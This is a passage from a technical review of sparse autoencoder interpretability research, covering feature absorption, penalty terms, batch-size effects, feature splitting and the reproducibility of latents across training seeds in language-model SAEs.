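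Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, adapted the method to work at every layer and to include partial absorption and cases where several latents share the missing letter. They evaluated more than 200 SAEs and found less absorption at higher L0. This agrees with the arithmetic, since saving one active latent matters less when more latents may fire.

The amount of absorption also depends strongly on the model. With BatchTopK SAEs at k = 100, Jin and colleagues measured an absorption score of 0.19 in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, 0.11 in layer 20, 0.15 in Llama 3 8B and only 0.007 in Qwen3 8B. Training on more varied text left the Gemma layer 12 score at 0.19. Part of the difference between models might come from the metric, which can detect little absorption in a model that represents first letters weakly.

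### A penalty that compares tokens

L1 and TopK treat each token separately. To discourage absorption, Jin and colleagues add a penalty that covers a whole batch. For each latent i, they find the latent j with the most similar decoder direction and add a term proportional to

ρ²(‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖)

Here Zᵢ is the list of latent i's activations on all tokens in the batch, ‖Zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares, and ρ is the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions, or zero if that is negative.

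The table applies this to a batch of 100 tokens. Feature a occurs alone on 20 of them and together with b on five.

| Solution | Active latents, total | L1, total | ‖Z₁‖ + ‖Z₂‖ | With the weight ρ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents (α = 0) | 30 | 30.0 | 7.24 | 0 |
| One-third absorbed (α = 1/3) | 30 | 28.6 | 7.07 | 0.71 |
| Fully absorbed (α = 1) | 25 | 27.1 | 7.63 | 3.82 |

Full absorption lowers L0 and L1 but raises the sum of norms. The sum is lowest at

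α = 1/(1 + √(S_a/S_b))

where S_a is the sum of a's squared activations on tokens without b, and S_b is the same sum for b. (The main text of the paper misplaces the 1 in this formula, but the derivation gives this result.) In the SAEs of Jin and colleagues, the median ratio S_a/S_b was about 82, which puts the minimum at α = 0.10. The sum of norms alone would therefore reduce absorption but not eliminate it. The weight ρ² provides the remaining pressure, because it falls to zero when the two directions are perpendicular.

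Jin and colleagues tested the penalty on BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents, training each on layer 12 activations from Gemma 2 2B over 500 million tokens. OrtSAE, an earlier method, penalizes similar decoder directions without comparing activations across tokens. The table gives means and 95% confidence intervals over five seeds.

| Method | Absorption | Latents per first letter | Output similarity (1 = unchanged) |
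|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 1.10 ± 0.07 | 0.9621 |
| BatchTopK with the new penalty | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.04 ± 0.02 | 0.9628 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 1.06 ± 0.02 | 0.9615 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 1.07 ± 0.04 | 0.9597 |

The penalty cut absorption by about two-thirds without harming reconstruction. Since the optimizer settings stayed the same, most of the absorption in the baseline must depend on the loss function. It is less clear that comparing tokens caused the reduction, because OrtSAE reduced absorption nearly as much and the two methods' confidence intervals overlap.

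If absorption varied as much as it did in the baseline runs here, an experiment with five seeds per batch size could reliably detect an effect of batch size only if it changed absorption by at least roughly 0.03 to 0.04.

### How the penalty depends on batch size

All the SAEs in these tests used a batch size of 2,048, but the formula implies that batch size affects the penalty's strength, because ‖Zᵢ‖ grows with the square root of the number of tokens. If the loss averages the reconstruction error over the batch, as is usual, going from 2,048 to 131,072 tokens makes the penalty eight times as strong relative to that error. Jin and colleagues chose a coefficient of 5 and found that 10 harmed reconstruction. At the larger batch size, a coefficient of 5 would act like 40, so users would need to reduce it.

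The sum of norms also works as intended only if a batch contains the right mix of tokens. In a one-token batch it equals the L1 penalty, which absorption lowers. When b appears once in a batch, separate latents give a lower sum than absorption only if a appears without b at least twice. If a appears without b on one token in 10,000, a batch of 2,048 tokens contains no such token 81% of the time, while a batch of 131,072 contains about 13. In small batches, the sum of norms therefore pushes rare features toward absorption, although the weight ρ² still pushes against it.

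The penalty's effect also depends on batch size because of a shortcut in the program. To save computation, the program applies the penalty only at every fifth update and searches for similar latents within random groups of 8,192. Two given latents among 65,536 share a group about one time in eight, so the penalty can act on them in about one update out of 40. Over 500 million tokens, that is about 6,100 updates at a batch size of 2,048, but only about 95 at 131,072.

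Jin and colleagues looked for signs that rare features benefit less, but did not find more absorption for rarer first letters. However, they describe the SAE in this test only as a BatchTopK SAE, so it may not have included the penalty. First letters are also fairly common features. A letter that begins one token in 1,000 would still appear about twice in a batch of 2,048 tokens.

### Splitting in larger dictionaries

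A small example shows why a wider dictionary can have a different best solution even if the optimizer stays the same.

Let the unit vector c represent a general feature, such as "punctuation mark", and let the unit vectors u and v represent two specific ones, such as "comma" and "question mark". All three are perpendicular to each other. Half of the relevant tokens have the activation vector c + u, and the other half have c + v.

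| Latents used for the concept | L0 | L1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, along c + (u + v)/2 | 1 | 1.22 | 0.5 |
| Two, along c + u and c + v | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Three, along c, u and v | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If the SAE has only one latent for the concept, the best choice is a general punctuation latent. With two, it can remove the error completely by splitting the concept. With three, it could represent each feature separately, but this would double L0 without improving the reconstruction, so a larger dictionary doesn't restore the general latent.

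Splitting this concept reduces the average error by an amount equal to half the concept's frequency, so a dictionary with few spare latents should split common concepts first, and a wider one should also split rarer ones. The new latents fire less often than the latent they replace, which makes them more sensitive to batch size, according to the earlier calculations. The loss function may therefore determine whether a concept should split, while the batch size affects how well the SAE learns the parts.

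Splitting and density can also occur together. In layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found 114 latents that raise or lower the scores of next tokens with a particular first letter, and 21 of them were dense. Others were much narrower. For example, a latent for tokens that begin with "br" fires on 0.6% of tokens. The number of dense latents can therefore depend on how finely a dictionary divides such a group.

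Karvonen and colleagues compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Absorption increased with dictionary size for every kind of SAE, but only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. They suggest that splitting explains why larger dictionaries separate concepts less well. However, they trained all sizes on the same number of tokens, so some of the effect of size could come from larger dictionaries getting less training per latent.

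The usual measure of splitting is too coarse to detect small effects. It counts how many latents are needed to detect each of the 26 first letters. A score of 1.04 means 27 latents in total, so only one letter is split. The BatchTopK baseline of Jin and colleagues scored 1.10, about one and a half latents more. This measure could reliably show the effect of a change in batch size only if the change split or reunited several letters.

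### Loss functions that keep general latents

Matryoshka SAEs order their latents and require the first few to reconstruct the input without the rest. *SynthSAEBench* gives the loss as

L = Σ_m (‖x − x̂_m‖² + λS_m) + αL_aux

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents, S_m is their sparsity penalty, and L_aux is an extra loss for dead latents, with α as its coefficient. An SAE with 4,096 latents might use m = 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096.

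In the example with "short", suppose the latent for a is among the first 128 and the latent for b is not. The first 128 latents then leave a squared error of 1 on "short", from b, if the latent for a fires, and 2 if it does not. Absorption still improves sparsity, but it now also adds 1 to this group's squared error on every such token. This discourages absorption only when at least one group includes the general latent but not the specific one.

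In the comparison above, the Matryoshka SAE had less than a fifth of the baseline's absorption and slightly worse reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues also found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on absorption and several related tests, particularly at L0 between 40 and 200. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka SAEs often had no advantage.

Cao and colleagues build the hierarchy into the SAE. In their Tree SAE, each latent below the top level has a parent and can fire only if the parent fires, so a specific latent can't fire in place of its parent. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the upper levels must also reconstruct the input without the lower ones. On GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents and L0 between 32 and 80, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs and less than TopK SAEs.

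Tree SAEs have more dead latents than the other types because when a parent stops firing, its children can't fire either. To limit this, the program moves dead latents to parents with a high accumulated loss at a fixed interval, counted in batches. A comparison of batch sizes would have to adjust this interval, as with resampling.

### Known features and too low an L0

With artificial data, researchers can check a dictionary against the features that generated it. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) began with five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, each present in 40% of samples, so the true L0 was 2. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with L0 = 2 learned all five features correctly.

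They then started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with L0 = 1.8, and it moved away from that solution. The latents for the other four features each took on a component of the shared feature, or a negative component when the correlations were negative. Failure to find the correct solution can't explain this result, because training started there.

A larger version had 50 features in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. When the SAE's L0 was also 11, it again learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct directions and the same L0. Because the incorrect dictionary reconstructed the data better, a better optimizer would not have avoided it. An L0 of 18 also produced mixtures, though many latents remained correct.

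The optimization in these experiments was easy because even the rarest of the 50 features occurred on 5% of samples, or 25 times in each batch of 500. The results show that a wrong dictionary can have a lower loss than the correct one, but the data had no features rare enough that batch size might matter.

Optimizer settings could also make latents mix features by changing L0 in a JumpReLU SAE, where training determines L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that JumpReLU SAEs on their artificial data stayed near the correct L0 over a wide range of penalty strengths, which would limit this effect. Comparing batch sizes with BatchTopK avoids this problem because BatchTopK fixes L0.

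The correct L0 for real models is unknown. In BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, small groups of latents detected known concepts best when L0 was around 200. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. If that is too low, the mixed features in these SAEs result partly from the choice of L0, and changing the batch size would not remove them.

### Rarely firing latents in SynthSAEBench

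*SynthSAEBench* is a harder test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Firing rates range from 0.0005 to 0.4, and about two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies in which a child feature can occur only with its parent. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents and trains on 200 million samples.

No SAE recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 score of about 0.88 (1 is perfect) for how well single latents detect the features. Linear probes given the correct labels averaged 0.97. The benchmark's developers attribute the SAEs' shortfall to their design and training dynamics, because the data was built to meet the assumptions behind SAEs. But the SAEs had only one latent for every four features, and with so few latents, mixing features can lower the loss. The gap between the SAEs and the probes therefore doesn't show whether the loss function or the optimizer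 is responsible.

The rarely firing latents that counted as dead at low L0 provide better evidence about the optimizer. *SynthSAEBench* suggests that the SAEs had settled into poor local minima, where no small change lowers the loss even though better solutions exist. Even the rarest feature occurs about 500 times in a million samples, so a latent that almost never fires can't be tracking a rare feature, and BatchTopK has no penalty that rewards leaving a latent unused. Replacing a dead latent with a copy of a live one, and letting only one of the two fire on each sample, would keep the loss the same. The copies could then specialize to lower it.

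The loss still contributes, because dead latents became common only when L0 was well below the true value of 34. For Matryoshka SAEs, a separate revival loss for each group of latents reduced the number of dead latents but did not eliminate them. The developers tried only one batch size and one learning rate, so it is unknown whether other settings would avoid these minima.

The benchmark would suit such a test. Each run takes 15 to 20 minutes on one processor at the recommended batch size, so 30 runs would take about 10 hours. Researchers can also lower the minimum firing rate to include features that appear in only a few batches.

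### Absorption over the course of training

The arithmetic and the changes to the loss function explain why SAEs absorb features, but not how far absorption progresses before training stops. Batch size could affect that.

Karvonen and colleagues evaluated TopK and ReLU SAEs with about 16,000 latents at several points in training, up to 500 million tokens. Many of the measures reached most of their final values by 50 million tokens and then improved slowly. They summarize the measures together, so this does not show when absorption changes during training. They also caution that larger dictionaries may benefit from longer training.

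Jin and colleagues made a more direct comparison by repeating their tests with 1 billion tokens instead of 500 million. Absorption rose from 0.27 to 0.30 with TopK, from 0.19 to 0.21 with BatchTopK and from 0.08 to 0.11 with OrtSAE. It stayed at 0.07 with their own penalty and fell from 0.04 to 0.02 with Matryoshka. The longer runs used one seed each, and the rise for BatchTopK is within the variation between seeds. The results are therefore only weak evidence that absorption is a gradual process that continues as long as it lowers the loss.

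If absorption is gradual, a larger batch could slow it when the token budget and learning rate stay the same. Only tokens that contain "short" train the general latent to stop firing on that word. If these make up one token in 100,000, then by the earlier estimate for Adam, the relevant weights can move about 17,000 times the learning rate over 500 million tokens at a batch size of 4,096, but only about 2,400 times the learning rate at 131,072. The SAE with the larger batch could therefore end with less absorption just because it is less trained.

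Gradient noise might have a separate effect on absorption. With an L1 penalty, every small step toward absorption lowers the penalty, so training can reach it without noise. Under TopK, a partial step has no sparsity benefit until the general latent drops out of the top k. Noise could move training past that point, and small batches produce more noise. No experiment has tested this. A fair test would compare batch sizes at the same final loss as well as after the same number of tokens.

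## Repeated runs: which latents come back

Researchers repeat a training run with a different random seed to test whether two SAEs with the same data and loss function learn much the same latents. They might, because absorption, splitting and many dense latents lower the loss. Some latents come back in nearly every run, and others in almost none.

### How to compare two dictionaries

The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, so researchers have to pair up the latents of two SAEs before comparing them. They measure the cosine similarity of decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They then use the Hungarian algorithm to pair each latent in one SAE with exactly one latent in the other, maximizing the total similarity. Researchers usually count a pair as a match if its similarity is at least 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees or less.

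*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose) uses a stricter rule. It matches encoder directions and decoder directions separately, and counts a latent as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both similarities reach 0.7. A simpler rule pairs each latent with the latent in the other SAE whose decoder direction is most similar, even if several latents get the same partner. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that this rule and one-to-one matching of decoder directions gave sets of matched latents that overlapped by 98%.

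Some similarity arises by chance. The cosine similarity of two random directions in d dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√d. But each latent's partner is the best of many candidates, and the best of n random directions has a similarity of roughly

√(2 ln n / d)

For 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions, this is 0.16. A similarity of 0.7 is almost never due to chance, but an average similarity of 0.2 would mean very little. The formula assumes the directions are spread evenly over all dimensions. If the activations vary mainly in a few dimensions, latents from different runs will look more alike by chance.

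### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose found that, by their strict rule, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on an MLP of Pythia-160M shared 42% after 8 billion tokens. The overlap fell with wider dictionaries or larger k, and rose with longer training. Earlier studies had found over 90% overlap for GPT-2, but they used smaller ReLU SAEs.

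Many of the unshared latents are interpretable. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it was 86.5% accurate at predicting when it fires. The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and an unrelated description. A single run therefore misses interpretable latents that another run finds.

Gerasimov and colleagues used many more runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and calculated how often each latent in one SAE had a match in the other 95. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. They also measured stability for other types of SAE, all with 16,384 latents.

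| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

Both groups found TopK less stable than ReLU at similar sparsity, although in this study the ReLU SAE reconstructed the activations less well. Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK's abrupt switching of latents creates more local optima. TopK and BatchTopK were about equally stable, so sharing one pool of activations across the batch had no visible effect at this study's batch size of 8,192 tokens.

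Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, found the opposite ranking. The average similarity of their matched pairs reached about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and was lower for ReLU SAEs. This average is not the share of latents that match. If half the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and half 0.65, the average would be 0.80, but only half would reach the 0.7 threshold.

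The choice of measure may also explain the reversed ranking. The ReLU SAEs that Song and colleagues trained had many rarely firing latents, which agreed poorly between runs and lowered the average. Song and colleagues also chose the settings with the highest agreement for each type of SAE, whereas Paulo and Belrose compared the types at similar sparsity. The better evidence suggests that ReLU SAEs are more stable at similar L0.

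In the TopK SAEs of Song and colleagues, the average similarity of latents between runs rose steadily with firing rate, from 0.51 for latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens to 0.96 for those that fired more than 26,700 times. Paulo and Belrose found a less regular pattern. The most frequent latents appeared in all nine of their runs and the rarest in only one, but many unshared latents fired more often than shared ones.

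### Why unstable latents need not be noise

Unstable latents have less effect on the language model than stable ones. In the GPT-2 SAEs, they fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of each kind, with four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than makes up for the unstable latents' lower firing rate. Removing the stable latents still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more. Unstable latents also tend to respond to spelling more often than stable ones do. The word "substring" appears in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

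The directions of unstable latents suggest that they have structure shared across runs, although the results above would fit the view that they are noise. Individual unstable latents rarely reappear, but together they cover much the same part of activation space in every run. The main directions among one run's unstable latents account for most of the variation among another run's. A simple classifier trained to recognize unstable latents by their directions in one SAE worked almost as well on the others.

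A subspace can recur across runs even when its latents do not. For example, suppose part of every activation vector varies freely in three dimensions, with no preferred direction. One SAE can represent this part with six latents, a pair of opposite directions for each of the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another SAE can use the perpendicular axes (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. On almost every token, both SAEs activate three of these latents and reconstruct this part perfectly. But no latent in one has a similarity above 0.67 with any latent in the other, so none of them match. Because the data determine only the subspace, the axes each SAE learns depend on its random initialization.

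Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed this mechanism on synthetic data with 80 ordinary features in 32 dimensions and 20 features confined to a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 ordinary features nearly every time, while latents for the features in the plane reappeared in only about 25% of runs.

The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker. The unstable latents' directions have an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable latents. This difference may be partly because there are only about a fifth as many unstable latents as stable ones. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would contain about 60% of any direction's squared length, so some overlap between runs is inevitable. Gerasimov and colleagues do not conclude that every unstable latent arises from an arbitrary choice of axes.

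In another experiment, they built new SAEs from the latents that recurred most often across runs and trained them briefly. Some of the latents moved toward less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions improve the reconstruction. This is further evidence that unstable latents can carry information about the activations, even though their exact directions are a poor guide to how the model organizes that information.

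### Agreement keeps rising after the loss levels off

Two SAEs can get close to their final loss long before their dictionaries agree. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The loss levelled off after 20 passes through the data, but at that point dictionaries from different runs were no more alike than random ones. The similarity of TopK dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 passes and reached 0.73, or 2.44 times the chance level.

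*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes the same sequence. When reconstruction appeared to have converged, decoder similarity between runs could still be within 1.5% of chance. Longer training made the decoder directions more alike, but similarity in when the latents fire and how they affect the model increased more slowly.

Resampling dead latents can make agreement between runs look better than it is if the measurement is taken soon afterward. In Liu's experiments, similarity jumped to 0.888 after 10 passes and then fell below its level in the ordinary runs. This is probably because resampling takes new directions from the data, so different runs receive similar latents before training has shaped them.

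*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that matched the reference under the strict rule was 2%, 17% and 29%. For ReLU SAEs it was 28%, 41% and 47%. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens.

The SAEs in these comparisons probably had the same starting weights. Two of the paper's three examples of matched latents have the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different. Sharing starting weights should make matching easier, so the 2% figure is especially low.

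The paper also leaves unclear whether the amount of data or the number of updates matters. It reports the same number of updates for every budget, but also states that each activation was used only once. Both cannot be true at its batch size of 2,048, since 5 million tokens fill about 2,400 batches and 500 million fill about 244,000. If the smaller budgets meant fewer updates, their low agreement could come from too few updates rather than too little data.

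Longer training does not make runs agree completely. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable latents fell early in training, was 9.8% at 1 billion tokens, and had levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion.

A change to the loss function can raise agreement much more, though possibly because it leaves fewer latents alive. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on the squared size of the weights. In TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the share of live latents that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But with k = 40, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 latents alive. The number of shared latents therefore rose much less than their share did, from at most about 330 to about 600.

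Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty helps mostly by finding a suitable dictionary size. They could have tested this by training an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents, but did not. Until someone makes that comparison, dictionary size is the more likely explanation, because narrower dictionaries also agree more across runs in other experiments.

### What seeds can show about batch size

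Paulo and Belrose, like Gerasimov and colleagues, changed only the starting weights between seeds, so all their runs saw the same data in the same order. Their results show that the loss function and the data do not fully determine the dictionary, but they do not measure how much gradient noise contributes to the differences between seeds.

To measure that, researchers could start several runs from identical weights and shuffle the data differently in each. If small-batch runs then diverged more than large-batch runs after the same number of updates at the same learning rate, gradient noise would be the likely cause.

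Disagreement between seeds also doesn't show that batch size changes the dictionary in a consistent direction. To show that, SAEs trained with different batch sizes must differ more than SAEs trained with the same batch size and different seeds. Suppose two SAEs with the same batch size share 50% of their latents on average, whether that size is 4,096 or 131,072. If two SAEs with different batch sizes share only 35%, batch size probably affects which latents appear, but if they also share 50%, it has no detectable effect.

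Such a test needs at least four seeds per batch size. With three, there are only 10 ways to divide the six SAEs into two groups of three, so the division by batch size would give the largest difference by chance 10% of the time. With four, there are 35 ways to divide the eight SAEs, and that chance falls to about 3%. The large number of pairs does not help much, because each SAE appears in several of them.

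A low match rate between batch sizes would not show which one gives the better dictionary. To find out, the researchers would also have to measure dead latents, splitting and absorption in every run.

The number of updates could also distort this comparison. Agreement keeps rising after the loss levels off, so SAEs trained with larger batches might agree less only because they receive fewer updates on the same number of tokens. This is an inference, because none of these studies varied the batch size, and agreement might depend on the number of tokens rather than updates.

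In the experiments of Song and colleagues, the rarest latents agree least across runs. They also have the noisiest gradients, so batch size could plausibly affect their stability. But rarity does not explain all instability, since unstable latents in the GPT-2 SAEs fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, or about 15 times in a batch of 8,192 tokens.

### Are the features the model's own?

Some researchers see an SAE's dictionary as a partial list of the features the model uses. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the best recent argument for this view in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed set of M, and that different sparse combinations give clearly different vectors. They prove that this set is the only efficient one if the features also occur in sufficiently varied combinations. No other dictionary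 can describe every activation exactly with fewer than K directions per input. A dictionary with fewer than M directions would need at least 2K of them for some inputs.

Under Peng and colleagues' second theorem, a dictionary too small to hold all the features should still recover the most common ones, so a wider dictionary should add to those features instead of replacing them. To test this, they trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance.

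The theory also predicts that a general feature lost to splitting will return in a wide enough dictionary. This happened with the feature for words that begin with "a". But this loss did not occur when the narrower SAEs had the same k as the widest ones, so too small a k may have caused the splitting.

The 70% figure is compatible with the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found for Llama 3 8B. The SAEs behind the 70% figure have little or no spare capacity, with 4,096 latents for embeddings of 3,072 or 4,096 dimensions. An SAE with 131,000 latents may contain the same common features plus many rarer latents that differ between runs. The theorems assume that a true set of features exists, and the second also assumes that training gets reasonably close to the lowest possible loss. The experiments support these assumptions but do not prove them.

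Runs can also disagree without their latents being wrong, because an SAE with more latents than the data has true features can match those features closely in different ways. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on synthetic data with 80 true features. The average similarity was 0.95 between the SAEs and the true features, but only 0.77 between one SAE and another.

Song and colleagues also use a uniqueness theorem to argue that TopK SAEs can agree in principle. The theorem assumes perfect reconstruction and data that cover enough combinations of latents. For 16,384 latents and k = 64, that means more than 10³⁶⁰ examples. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem gives no estimate of how closely real SAEs should agree.

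Paulo and Belrose take the opposite view, that an SAE gives one useful decomposition among several. Their best argument is that SAEs trained on the same data with the same loss function learn different dictionaries, many of the latents they don't share are interpretable, and the training objective gives no reason to treat one dictionary as the model's own. They also point out that wider SAEs agree less, though one might expect them to converge on the full list of features. Peng and colleagues can attribute this to the tail of rare features, but that explanation fails if the model represents some information in a subspace with no preferred axes, because no choice of individual latents would then be the right one.

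In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in synthetic data while explaining 71% of the variance. On real activations, SAEs with some parts fixed at random values scored about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's behavior (0.73 against 0.72). Good scores on these tests therefore don't show that an SAE has found the model's own features.

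Stability across seeds is more informative than the scores of automatic latent descriptions. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, but the descriptions could still score well. This suggests that many stable latents depend on something the language model learned.

But a latent can also recur because the same mistake lowers the loss in every run. Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty for any seed, so a latent for words that begin with S could fail to fire on "short" each time. Recurrence is good evidence that a latent did not arise by chance from the starting weights, but weak evidence that it exactly matches one of the model's features.

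### Which claims survive a change of run

Researchers often remove a latent to see what it does, and they may want to know whether removing its counterpart in another run would have the same effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tests this on the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a latent, separately removed its match from another SAE, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

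Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and SAE size. No pairs passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions or when Li shuffled the matches. The exact percentages may not carry over to language models, partly because each SAE was trained for at least 80 epochs on the same 4,000 images.

Li also gives a formula for the difference at the layer where the latent is removed:

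error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, ρ is the similarity of the two latents' activations across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. For given c and ρ, the smallest possible error is 1 − c²ρ², which is below a quarter only if cρ is at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder similarity of 0.7 therefore fails at this layer even if both latents fire on exactly the same tokens. Applying the same limit at this layer correctly predicted the result of the full test for at least 98.7% of pairs on the first set of test images. So latents that count as shared in the seed studies are not always interchangeable when someone edits the model.

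If removing a latent's direction changes the model's answers, that result holds for the direction regardless of which run found it. Claiming that the latent is one of the model's own units requires more evidence, at least a close match in most of several other runs. When individual latents don't recur, a claim about the subspace they span may still hold.

Claims that a latent is absent are the least secure. If one SAE has no latent for deception, another run might produce one, since about a third of the latents in the nine Pythia-160M runs appeared in only one run. Counts also need repeated runs. If one SAE splits a concept into five latents, we know such a split is possible, but another seed might produce three or eight.
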